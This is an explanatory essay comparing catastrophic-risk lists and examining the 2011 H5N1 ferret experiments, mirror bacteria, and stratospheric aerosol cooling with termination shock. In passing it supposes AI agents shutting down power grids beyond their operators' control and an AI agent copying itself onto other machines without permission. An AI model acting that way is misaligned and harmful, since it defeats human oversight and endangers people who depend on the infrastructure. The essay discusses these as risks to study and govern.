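Grouping engineered diseases with natural ones is useful for emergency planners, because hospitals need beds and vaccines whether a virus came from a bat or a laboratory. However, the evidence for the two is very uneven. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for assessing the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. A single estimate for all pandemics would make the engineered risk seem more precisely known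 than it is. Willis and colleagues avoided part of this problem by plotting natural and intentional pandemics separately in a chart of evidence quality.

The classification of climate intervention changes more, because RAND lists it as a remedy instead of a danger. RAND's table of possible responses includes experimental geoengineering to offset warming. Geoengineering appears again under supervolcanoes, as a way to warm the planet after an eruption by adding greenhouse agents to the upper atmosphere. Willis and colleagues call these volcanic options theoretical and untested. RAND has no separate heading for the harm that geoengineering itself could do, such as termination shock, which a planner considering the remedy would want to know about.

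AI fits awkwardly among the other five risks because it is a technology that might cause events that kill people, whereas a pandemic or an asteroid impact is such an event. Willis and colleagues considered AI's most significant consequences to include worsening other catastrophic risks, among them nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as well as destabilising governments and infrastructure or leaving humans without power over their own future. RAND researchers returned to the first of these in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause extinction through other technologies. An AI-designed pandemic could fall under two of the six headings, so adding up the six risks might count it twice.

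The list does usefully put AI next to dangers that scientists understand much better. Astronomers can observe asteroids, and rocks preserve a record of past impacts. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and they called the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They could recommend faster development of vaccines and treatments for pandemics, but for AI they marked response and recovery as "not applicable", because nobody knows what the catastrophe would look like. They did suggest human oversight of AI and keeping the ability to modify or withdraw a system.

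RAND's threshold is closer to an existential one than the Forum's, though humanity would survive most of what it covers. The Act defines global catastrophic risk in much the usual way, but it counts only human extinction as existential. Willis and colleagues also considered a numerical threshold from a paper for the UN's disaster office, 10 million deaths (about one person in 800) or $10 trillion in damage. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people every year, so they concluded that the threshold must be meant for new events rather than familiar causes of death. They also counted slow damage, such as damage from AI that people gradually build into critical infrastructure.

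### The same catastrophe in each list

The practical differences are easiest to see with imaginary cases. The table applies the Forum's 2024 definitions.

| Catastrophe | Graabak and colleagues | World Economic Forum | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a pathogen that they designed with the help of AI | Biotechnology, with AI as an accelerator | AI, frontier technologies, infectious diseases, and biological hazards | Pandemics, with AI as an amplifier |
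| A war stops aerosol cooling and temperatures jump | Climate intervention | Frontier technologies | No clear place; climate change is closest |
| AI agents shut down power grids and their operators cannot stop them | Advanced AI | AI, and disruption of critical infrastructure | AI |

The think tank's list is the most useful for preventing the first catastrophe, since it directs attention to the companies that supply DNA and the developers of AI models. But it leaves out natural threats, so a government that followed only this list might neglect the ordinary influenza virus, which can cause a pandemic without any technology. RAND's list corrects that omission, but readers have to search its chapter on pandemics for biotechnology. The Forum's list records what worries influential people, which helps explain where political attention goes, but it is a poor guide to how much danger each field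 poses.

The second case shows a weakness in sorting risks by disaster. Termination shock would come from a remedy for climate change, and an agency responsible for climate damage might not consider the remedy its responsibility. RAND's arrangement has a similar gap in biology, because an engineered organism that destroyed crops or wild ecosystems without making people ill would not be a pandemic. The Act's original phrase, "emerging technologies", would have covered such an organism.

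## Mirror bacteria and the H5N1 flu experiments

Willis and colleagues found little evidence for judging the risk of an engineered pandemic, partly because nobody has confirmed that one has happened. Fears of one rest on laboratory results and on reasoning about how organisms spread. Two disputes among biologists show how strong those grounds are. One was about experiments that made a bird flu virus more contagious, and the other is about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

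### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that occasionally infects people, mostly those who handle poultry. Between 2003 and early 2012, health authorities confirmed about 600 human cases, and nearly 60 percent of those patients died. The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another, and some virologists doubted that it could evolve to do so.

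In 2011 two teams found that the H5N1 flu virus could probably become able to spread through the air between people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use because flu affects them much as it affects people. The ferrets that caught the altered viruses this way survived, so neither team had shown that a virus could be both highly contagious and deadly in mammals. Nobody knows how either virus would have behaved in people.

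Supporters argued that the work could help prevent a pandemic. If scientists knew which changes made the virus contagious, laboratories could look for them in samples from sick birds, and vaccine makers could prepare before an outbreak. The benefit depended on laboratories testing birds quickly enough for someone to act, which many poorer countries could not do. The virus might also become contagious through changes that neither team had found. Critics thought these uncertain benefits did not justify making a virus that might escape.

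The US government took the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing them without certain details of the experiments, according to a chronology by the US National Academies. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board feared a terrorist might use the details. It also worried that more laboratories would take up the viruses once the details were public, which would raise the chance of an accident.

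The government adopted this advice, but in February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts to Geneva, and they favoured publishing both papers in full (Butler, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). One practical difficulty with withholding details was that nobody had a system for sharing them only with public health laboratories.

In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, but only a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further review. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that Michael Osterholm, a flu epidemiologist on the board who supported publishing only one of the papers, wrote to the National Institutes of Health to criticise the process. The institutes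 had funded both teams, and on 20 April their director announced that the government now supported full publication (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*). Both papers appeared within about two months.

In January 2012, while the argument continued, the two teams and other flu researchers called for a pause in experiments that might produce highly dangerous, highly transmissible H5N1 strains. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but by the time it ended, the methods of the original experiments were public.

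### Why publishing a result can be a hazard

A scientific paper can make it easier for someone else to produce a dangerous organism. Readers learn that a goal is achievable, which may persuade them to try, and the details save them from repeating the researchers' failures. Withholding the methods removes only part of this help. Fouchier had described the main result at a conference in September 2011, so people already knew that H5N1 could become contagious between mammals.

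The same information that would help a health laboratory recognise a dangerous virus might also help someone make one, and a journal could not print it for only one group of readers. Publication is also irreversible, because readers can remember a paper after the journal retracts it. These points do not settle whether the board was right to change its mind, because few people have the skill to use such a paper, and many of those who do could work out much of it themselves. But the board had to decide once, without knowing who would read the paper in twenty years or what equipment they would have.

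Scientists who warn of a danger face a similar problem, because a warning may draw attention to a weapon that nobody had thought of. The mirror bacteria group published a 300-page technical report anyway. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that George Church, a Harvard geneticist in the group, has said a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from the published research. If Church is right, silence would have hidden little from such a person and left funders and regulators unaware of the danger. The group also kept its case to a level of detail that most readers can check but few could use.

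### Why a released organism is hard to stop

A poisonous chemical becomes more dilute as it spreads, but a living organism can multiply. If it had enough food, one bacterium that divided every hour would have about 17 million descendants after a day, without further human action. A virus cannot multiply alone, but it can multiply inside the cells of the people it infects.

The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 shows how long the effects of one release may last. It was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, and many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It kept circulating for more than 30 years. If those scientists are right, a mistake by a few people infected many millions, and governments had no way to reverse it.

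Still, epidemics usually end long before they reach everyone. Suppose that each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity. In the simplest model, where everybody mixes freely, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

If R is 2, about 80 percent of people catch the disease. If R is 5, 99.3 percent do, which would still leave about 56 million of the world's 8 billion people uninfected. The outbreak ends because infected people meet too few people who can still catch the disease. The model assumes that people mix freely, but some live on remote islands or hide from an outbreak, so more would probably escape infection than it predicts. Some people also survive infection because their immune systems differ.

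Evolution can also limit a disease by making it milder. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common because infected rabbits lived longer and had more time to spread them. The surviving rabbits also bred resistant young, and rabbits are still a pest in Australia.

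Analysts who fear engineered pandemics, including Beckstead and Ord, point out that an engineer might combine a high death rate with easy spread or a long period without symptoms, even if natural selection rarely produces that mixture. This is plausible, but it falls well short of showing that extinction is possible. An engineered virus would begin to evolve as soon as it spread, and milder forms might replace it, as they did in rabbits. That precedent is only partly comforting, because the first wave killed nearly every rabbit it infected.

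Neither limit is reliable when a pathogen can live in many species or survive outside its hosts. A fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians can do both, and biologists have linked it to the decline of about 500 species and the probable extinction of 90. It can kill the last members of a rare species because common species keep it circulating. No known disease threatens humans in this way, but the fear is that mirror bacteria might.

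### How mirror bacteria might escape the usual limits

Many of life's molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form. The two forms contain the same atoms but fit other molecules differently, just as a left hand does not fit a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. In mirror bacteria, every such molecule in the cell would be reversed. Evolution cannot produce these bacteria from existing life because it proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once.

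If other life cannot attack mirror organisms, it may also be unable to control them. Some scientists once thought this separation would make mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined a separate industrial biology that would neither infect other life nor catch its diseases.

In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), a warning by 38 researchers from ten countries, including two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build mirror life themselves. The researchers wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, but that no one should create them without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

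They argue that mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which recognises microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. They would not need special adaptations to infect humans, so the same bacteria could infect many kinds of animal, and perhaps plants.

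The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some nutrients, since many are left- or right-handed. But others have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues thought many environments, including the insides of animals, contained enough of these for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow.

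If this is correct, the simple epidemic model is no longer very reassuring. In that model, people catch the disease only from other people, so it dies out when too few people are left to infect. Bacteria that lived in soil, water and other animals could infect the survivors repeatedly. Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, but they gave no probability. The loss of crops and ecosystems could also be catastrophic, even if many people resisted infection.

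The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria doubted that safeguards would work. Researchers could make the bacteria depend on a substance found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and another laboratory could build a version without it. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's soils, oceans and wildlife. John Glass, one of the group, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of them had found a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

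Adamala and colleagues saw little reason to take this risk. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without living mirror cells. The group therefore proposed no new restrictions on most research into individual molecules. But they wanted to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, because either would bring a living mirror cell much closer.

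### Who disputes the warning

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks the danger is too remote to justify limits on basic research. Zhu (2025) wrote that the laboratory took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest reported. It had also been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell. No one has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu compared early restrictions to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

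The comparison is weak because an electrical accident does not reproduce. Zhu's better argument is that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than the isolated molecules scientists have tested, because bacteria carry complex sugars whose handedness varies more than that of proteins. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubted that mirror bacteria would survive well in the wild, telling Scientific American they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage".

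Apart from whether the bacteria would be dangerous, there is disagreement about how much warning there would be. Zhu suggested treating the first ordinary cell built from parts as a checkpoint, because a mirror version would be much harder to build and regulators would still have time to act. But in a RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expected few reliable early warning signs and thought containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

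Zhu is right that caution has drawbacks, especially if rules for mirror cells slow the search for mirror drugs. But a checkpoint helps only if regulators notice that research has reached it and act before someone takes the next step. In 2024, the usual estimate was that mirror life could be possible in 10 to 30 years, but AI may shorten that time by speeding up research.

Other scientists have looked for a middle ground between allowing the research and banning it. John Evans and four colleagues proposed a series of decision points at which scientists would evaluate research before continuing, according to *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, even though the original alarm had not convinced him. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (National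 Academies, 2026), also record that speakers held a wide range of views and that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing.

Some of that evidence might only come from making the organism. Officials and experts at a UK government meeting in January 2025 noted that they "won't understand many risks" unless mirror life existed, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. However, scientists can safely answer part of the question by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, has called for such tests. His computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror*. It is less certain that mirror bacteria would escape the immune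 system.

### What scientists and governments did in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build and deploy mirror cells, according to Ireland. That year the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began supporting Kevin Esvelt's research on biosecurity, including whether mirror life was dangerous, according to Ornes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

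Scientists responded to the warning faster than governments did. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a February 2025 meeting signed a statement that no one should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two people who co-wrote the warning said in Think Global Health that year that, to their knowledge, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Kalra and colleagues later wrote that some laboratories had said they aimed to build a mirror cell. Both statements may be true if those laboratories have since changed their plans, but a voluntary halt is hard to verify.

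Several US funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the warning's recommendations, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The UK's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least agreed to forbid work aimed directly at making a mirror organism.

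The US government went further in July 2026 with a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. In a footnote, the United States Government (2026) counts creating mirror organisms as enhancing an agent's harmful consequences, so the funding ban includes them. The policy also covers experiments that make an agent more transmissible or change which species it infects, if serious harm to society could result. It would probably cover repeating the 2011 ferret experiments.

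The policy has large gaps. It does not ban privately funded work, though officials are considering further rules, and it allows most purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents. It may also stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers argued for investment in safer laboratories instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, worried that the wording could prove too loose or too strict, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). About half of the 40 projects the government had suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly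 and is treatable.

Refusing to fund research does not make it illegal, and as of September 2026 no government had outlawed creating mirror life, according to Huxiu. Kalra and colleagues urged the United States to work with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so. They considered secrecy unworkable and destabilising, and warned that cooperating only with allies could provoke the rivalry they wanted to avoid.

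### Copying and renunciation in AI

AI models, like organisms, can spread without becoming less powerful, but people usually do the copying. A trained model is a set of computer files, and a developer who lets the public download them cannot take them back. In this respect, a released model is more like the published flu papers than the flu virus. An AI agent that copied itself onto other machines without permission would be closer to an organism, but it would still need computers and electricity, whereas mirror bacteria might need only the nutrients in their surroundings.

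The comparison with publication also has limits. The flu board had only two papers to examine, while a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to check them all. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests or withdraw the model later, whereas a journal has no such control over a paper once people have read it.

Mirror life is an unusually easy technology to renounce. No company sells it, and few laboratories have the skills to pursue it. Scientists can also define clearly which organisms to forbid, and they can keep developing drugs from mirror molecules without making those organisms. General-purpose AI, by contrast, is already a commercial product, and the same improvements can make a model better at both medicine and cyberattacks. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that society was already "playing catch-up" with AI but still had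 time to act on mirror life.

Developers may find it easier to give up particular AI abilities. For example, they could train biological models without data on dangerous viruses, though this would somewhat hinder legitimate research. The agreement on mirror life has not yet faced comparable commercial pressure. Glass told Noema that a future drug company might promise to build mirror life safely and ask the public to trust its containment.

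## Cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols

Large volcanic eruptions show that aerosols can cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The planet cooled by about 0.4°C in two years, according to Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption*. *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* notes that warming returned quickly once the particles had fallen out. Stratospheric aerosol injection would use aircraft to imitate this effect continuously for decades. Scientists therefore have better evidence about how the cooling would begin than about the effects of sustaining it for that long.

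### How the cooling would work

Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. The gas would react with water vapour to form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, as a UN Environment Programme panel explains in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone* (2024). Winds would carry the droplets around the world, and they would cool the surface by reflecting roughly 1 percent of incoming sunlight back to space.

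MacMartin, Visioni and colleagues (2022), in *Scenarios for modeling solar radiation modification*, used a climate model to estimate how much sulphur this would take. They assumed that countries roughly kept their pledges under the Paris climate agreement, and that injections began in 2035 and held warming at 1.5°C. By about 2070 this required 1°C of cooling, which took 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, at least half of what Pinatubo released. Another half a degree took nearly as much again, because droplets grow larger in a thicker layer, and larger droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner.

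Releasing all the material along the equator gives the most cooling per tonne, but it cools the tropics too much and the poles too little. MacMartin and colleagues therefore simulated releases at four latitudes, two on each side of the equator, and adjusted the amounts every year.

The layer would have to be renewed constantly, because the droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Some researchers propose a temporary programme to lower the peak in global temperatures while countries cut emissions. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) presents this as more reasonable than an ever-growing programme alongside rising emissions. But a temporary programme could still last many decades, because its length would depend on how fast people removed carbon dioxide.

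Aerosols would do almost nothing about ocean acidification. Seawater absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes more acidic, which harms corals and shellfish whatever the temperature. The aerosols' side effects would include acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. In simulations by MacMartin and colleagues, starting injections in 2035 thinned the ozone over Antarctica, but starting in 2045 largely avoided this because older ozone-destroying chemicals had declined by then.

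Effects on rain and crops are harder to predict. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) reviews studies suggesting that monsoon regions would probably get less rain. Maize yields in China might rise and groundnut yields in India might fall. Many of those studies assumed releases at the equator, so a better-designed programme might have different effects.

### How fast the warming would return

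According to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018), termination shock can occur only if the aerosols are masking a lot of warming, the injections stop suddenly, and they do not resume for many months or longer.

The aerosols would leave the stratosphere gradually. The share remaining t years after the last flight is roughly e^(−t), or 98 percent after a week, 92 percent after a month and just under half after eight and a half months. Temperature responds even more slowly, because the oceans take a long time to warm. When MacMartin and colleagues simulated stopping the injections in 2055, the aerosols disappeared within a few years, but the temperature took about 15 years to reach the level it would have had without them.

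*Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2024) used climate simulations to build a faster model for estimating the effects of many different gaps in injection. SRM360's explainer *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) reports from this work that a one-year gap in a large programme would lose a fifth of the cooling. Reflective used the same model to simulate a programme that had run for ten years and was masking 0.5°C of warming. Two years after the flights stopped, about 0.2°C of the cooling was gone.

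If the same proportions hold for a programme masking 1°C, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Length of the gap | Warming that returns |
|---|---|
| A few months | Too little to matter |
| One year | 0.2°C |
| Two years | 0.4°C |
| Permanent | Nearly 1°C within 10 to 15 years |

The last row amounts to 0.7 to 1°C of warming per decade, plus any warming from new emissions. Parker and Irvine give a peak warming rate of about 0.2°C per decade with deep emission cuts and 0.5°C with very high emissions. The table is only a guide, because the speed of the rebound also depends on how long the programme has been running.

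A gap of a year or two in aerosol flights would be tolerable if the flights then resumed. MacMartin and colleagues found that many of the gap's effects might not be detectable against normal year-to-year variation in the climate.

A permanent stop would be much worse, largely because the warming would be so fast. Baum pointed out that farmers would struggle to choose crops for a climate that kept changing. SRM360 cites a study in which species would have to move almost three times faster than under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) adds that sudden warming could release carbon stored in nature and cause further warming.

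A small programme carries little of this danger. Parker and Irvine tentatively put the threshold at about 0.4°C of cooling. They assume that half of the masked warming would return within a decade and that people should accept at most 0.2°C of warming per decade. The simulations suggest the warming would return faster, at least for a young programme, so a safer limit might be 0.2 or 0.3°C.

People could also end a large programme gradually, but phasing out 1°C of cooling at 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years. MacMartin and colleagues simulated a ten-year phase-out and found it little better than stopping at once. A government that discovered a serious side effect would have to choose between decades more of that side effect and a rapid rise in temperature.

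### The double catastrophe

Everyone would have good reason to keep the flights going, so the most worrying case is one in which nobody is able to continue them. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double catastrophe*, described how a nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster might cause society to collapse and end the injections. Survivors already short of food, medicine and working governments would then face rapid warming. Baum later wrote that the combination could cause human extinction.

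Parker and Irvine replied that a programme could be made very hard to stop. Its aircraft would fly from many bases, and several countries could keep spare planes. After an attack or a regional disaster, any one of those countries would have months to restart the flights. The cost would rarely prevent a restart. If it came to $50 billion in the first year, the world's 20 largest economies would have to shrink by more than 90 percent before it exceeded 1 percent of their combined output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 percent.

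In an interview quoted in *Termination shock analysis*, the physicist David Keith said that even countries that had opposed the cooling would want to avoid a sudden stop, so a political decision to stop suddenly would in practice need the agreement of all the major countries. Parker and Irvine compare such opponents to people who fought the building of a nuclear power station, few of whom would want to shut it down by causing a meltdown.

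Tang and Kemp accept that spare planes would protect against terrorists and local disasters, but they doubt that governments would act sensibly after a global disaster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three billion extra vaccine doses would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion, yet production stayed far too low. Governments might likewise fail to resume aerosol cooling even if they could afford it, especially when millions of people need food and shelter first.

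Some disasters could also disable the main fleet and its backups together. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could cut electricity and satellite navigation across much of the world for months. Tang and Kemp cite estimates of its probability over about a decade that range from 0.46 to 20.3 percent, so the risk is very uncertain. They also cite a model-based estimate of 0.9 percent a year for the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war during a 50-year phase-out would be about 36 percent.

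That figure is not the chance of termination shock, because Brazil or India might still have aircraft to continue the spraying after a war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from burning cities would also cool the planet for several years before the warming arrived. Tang and Kemp found no study that had modelled a nuclear winter together with the end of aerosol cooling, so the size of the temperature swing is unknown.

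Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone would restart the flights. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of aerosol cooling and asset prices, assumes a constant chance of termination and rules out a later restart. These assumptions simplify the mathematics but leave out the main defence that Parker and Irvine propose. A more realistic model would need an estimate of how long flights would stop after each kind of disaster, and nobody has good evidence for that.

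### Could one country do it alone?

Aerosol cooling is cheap relative to national budgets. Parker and Irvine used the highest estimates available to them for a very large programme: $50 billion for equipment and then $12.5 billion a year. The yearly cost is about 1 percent of the Netherlands' GDP. The United States, China and at least a dozen other countries could easily pay it.

Aircraft are a bigger obstacle than money. A large programme would need hundreds of them. Existing engines could probably work at 21.5 kilometres, the altitude MacMartin and colleagues assumed, but the aircraft would need a new design. Only a few countries could develop such planes quickly, although others might eventually buy them.

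A country could start with small releases. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* describes a plan by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner to release 100,000 tonnes of sulphur in the first year and increase the amount steadily for 15 years. They calculated that this would halve the rate of warming. The last year would require about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur, or 3 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which is less than a third of what MacMartin and colleagues needed for 1°C of cooling.

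One state could impose its choice on everyone because the aerosols would spread around the world and no country could keep them out of its skies. If several countries injected aerosols without coordinating, the one that wanted the coolest planet would largely set the temperature. The others could cut their own injections, but to limit the cooling further, they would have to use sanctions or force, or try to warm the planet deliberately.

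Even so, a state acting alone would struggle to surprise other governments, which could see its flights and respond. MacMartin and colleagues expect a crisis over unauthorised flights to play out within months or about a year, before the cooling was large enough to measure. The danger at that stage would come from governments' actions against one another. Countries suffering drought might blame the flights even if the drought was natural, and scientists would have trouble proving them wrong.

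Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, considers the risk of one country acting alone overstated, but warns that the technology would bring risks of interstate conflict that are very hard to quantify. Both can be true, because countries could fight over a programme that many of them had agreed to start.

Efforts to prevent termination shock could make this problem worse. A country with spare aircraft to rescue a failed programme could also use them to add cooling that others did not want. And if many countries could keep the programme going, those it harmed might be unable to end it. Parker and Irvine acknowledge this, and note that it would be especially unfair if the people harmed were poor and had little political power.

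### Is the risk existential?

Tang and Kemp looked for ways aerosol cooling could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they defined as the loss of 10 to 25 percent of the world's population and serious disruption to a critical system. They found no known environmental effect of the aerosols that seemed capable of causing one on its own, though they could not rule out an unforeseen effect. Damage to farming, health or international relations might spread from one system to another, but the effects they found appeared modest. They were most concerned about termination shock after some other disaster.

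Extinction would take considerably more than a termination shock. In most cases, the planet would end up no hotter than if nobody had tried to cool it. The added harm comes from how quickly the planet warms and from the warming coming at a bad time. If it came after a nuclear war, survivors could lose several harvests, which might kill a great many people. But some regions would remain cool enough for farming, and nobody has shown how the warming would kill the people living there.

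This reassurance has exceptions. People might burn more fossil fuels because the cooling made warming seem less urgent, leaving the planet hotter after the cooling stopped than if it had never been cooled. Rapid warming might also trigger changes that gradual warming would not. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026) mentions a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward and the release of carbon from thawing soils. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how serious and manageable termination shock would be.

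Judging the risk also requires considering what would happen without aerosols. Baum warned that extreme warming could bring heat and humidity so high that people could not cool themselves by sweating, and anyone without air conditioning would die. In some of the worst scenarios, these conditions would occasionally occur across much of the world's land. Halstead puts the existential risk from the environmental effects of climate change at between less than 1 percent and 3.5 percent, and argues that aerosol cooling would eliminate it.

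Baum and colleagues proposed using aerosol cooling only if climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than the double catastrophe is. To apply this rule to existential risk, suppose that climate change poses a 1 percent risk, near the middle of Halstead's range on a logarithmic scale, and that cooling would remove it. Suppose also that a century-long programme had a 10 percent chance of meeting a disaster that stopped it for good. The risks would then be equal if termination shock turned one in ten of those disasters into an existential catastrophe that humanity would otherwise have escaped. One in ten seems far too high for a programme masking half a degree, but it is harder to dismiss for one masking four or five degrees.

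Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from how much warming they expect aerosols to mask. Parker and Irvine stress that a programme could stay small or end slowly. Tang and Kemp expect people to turn to aerosols in an emergency, when warming is already severe and countries are cooperating badly. They conclude that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but that relying heavily on aerosols would be imprudent. Halstead thinks termination shock is overstated, but finds only a tentative case for research and wants it to begin with governance and security. None of them shows that aerosol cooling is likely to end humanity. The evidence better supports the view that it could reduce one global catastrophic risk and make several others worse.

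The lock-in would probably not be existential either, because people could end their dependence on the aerosols by removing carbon dioxide and reducing the flights over several decades. That would be expensive, and a government might give up partway, but it would still be possible.

### Whether cooling could be a weapon

Aerosol cooling is a poor weapon because nobody could confine its effects to an enemy's territory. A state that tried to cause a drought abroad might damage its own harvest, and it would have to wait months or years for an uncertain result. Tang and Kemp report that earlier studies found direct use as a weapon unlikely, both for similar reasons and because armies already have better weapons.

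Operators would still have some control over regional effects. A programme that cooled one hemisphere much more than the other could shift tropical rain, and releases over the Arctic would affect monsoons less than releases near the equator. A state could choose a pattern that helped its own crops even if it harmed another country's. It could also threaten to start or stop flights to win concessions. Tang and Kemp worry that a programme begun for good reasons might gradually acquire such purposes.

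During the Vietnam War, the US military seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt North Vietnamese supply lines, and states later agreed to a treaty against such hostile uses of the weather. But seeding affects particular clouds for a few hours, so that campaign is weak evidence about whether a worldwide layer of aerosols would be useful in war.

The label "dual-use" fits aerosol cooling only loosely, because the same flights could help one country and harm another without anyone intending harm. A rule against hostile use would not prevent such harm, and courts would struggle to distinguish a selfish choice of flight latitude from an honest mistake.

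### The field in 2025 and 2026

Scientists have found it difficult to run even small outdoor experiments. Researchers at Harvard planned to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon and study how it behaved. In 2021 they called off a test flight in Sweden that would have released no dust, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Three months later the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington experiment that sprayed sea salt to study how to brighten clouds, a different way of reflecting sunlight.

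Companies have been less cautious. Make Sunsets, a US start-up, releases balloons containing sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The quantities are far too small to affect the climate. Stardust Solutions, which operates in Israel and the United States, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. Companies may speed up the engineering, but a firm that hopes to sell cooling to governments has a financial reason to play down the risks of cooling.

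The largest new public effort is a £57 million programme on cooling methods from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which announced its projects in May 2025. They include a few small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would expose mineral samples to the stratosphere and bring them back without releasing them. This avoids most environmental risk, but it can't show how a cloud of particles would spread.

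After Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, the country announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and in June 2025 Florida made it a felony to release substances into the air to change the weather, temperature or sunlight. Some supporters of the US laws believed that secret spraying was already under way.

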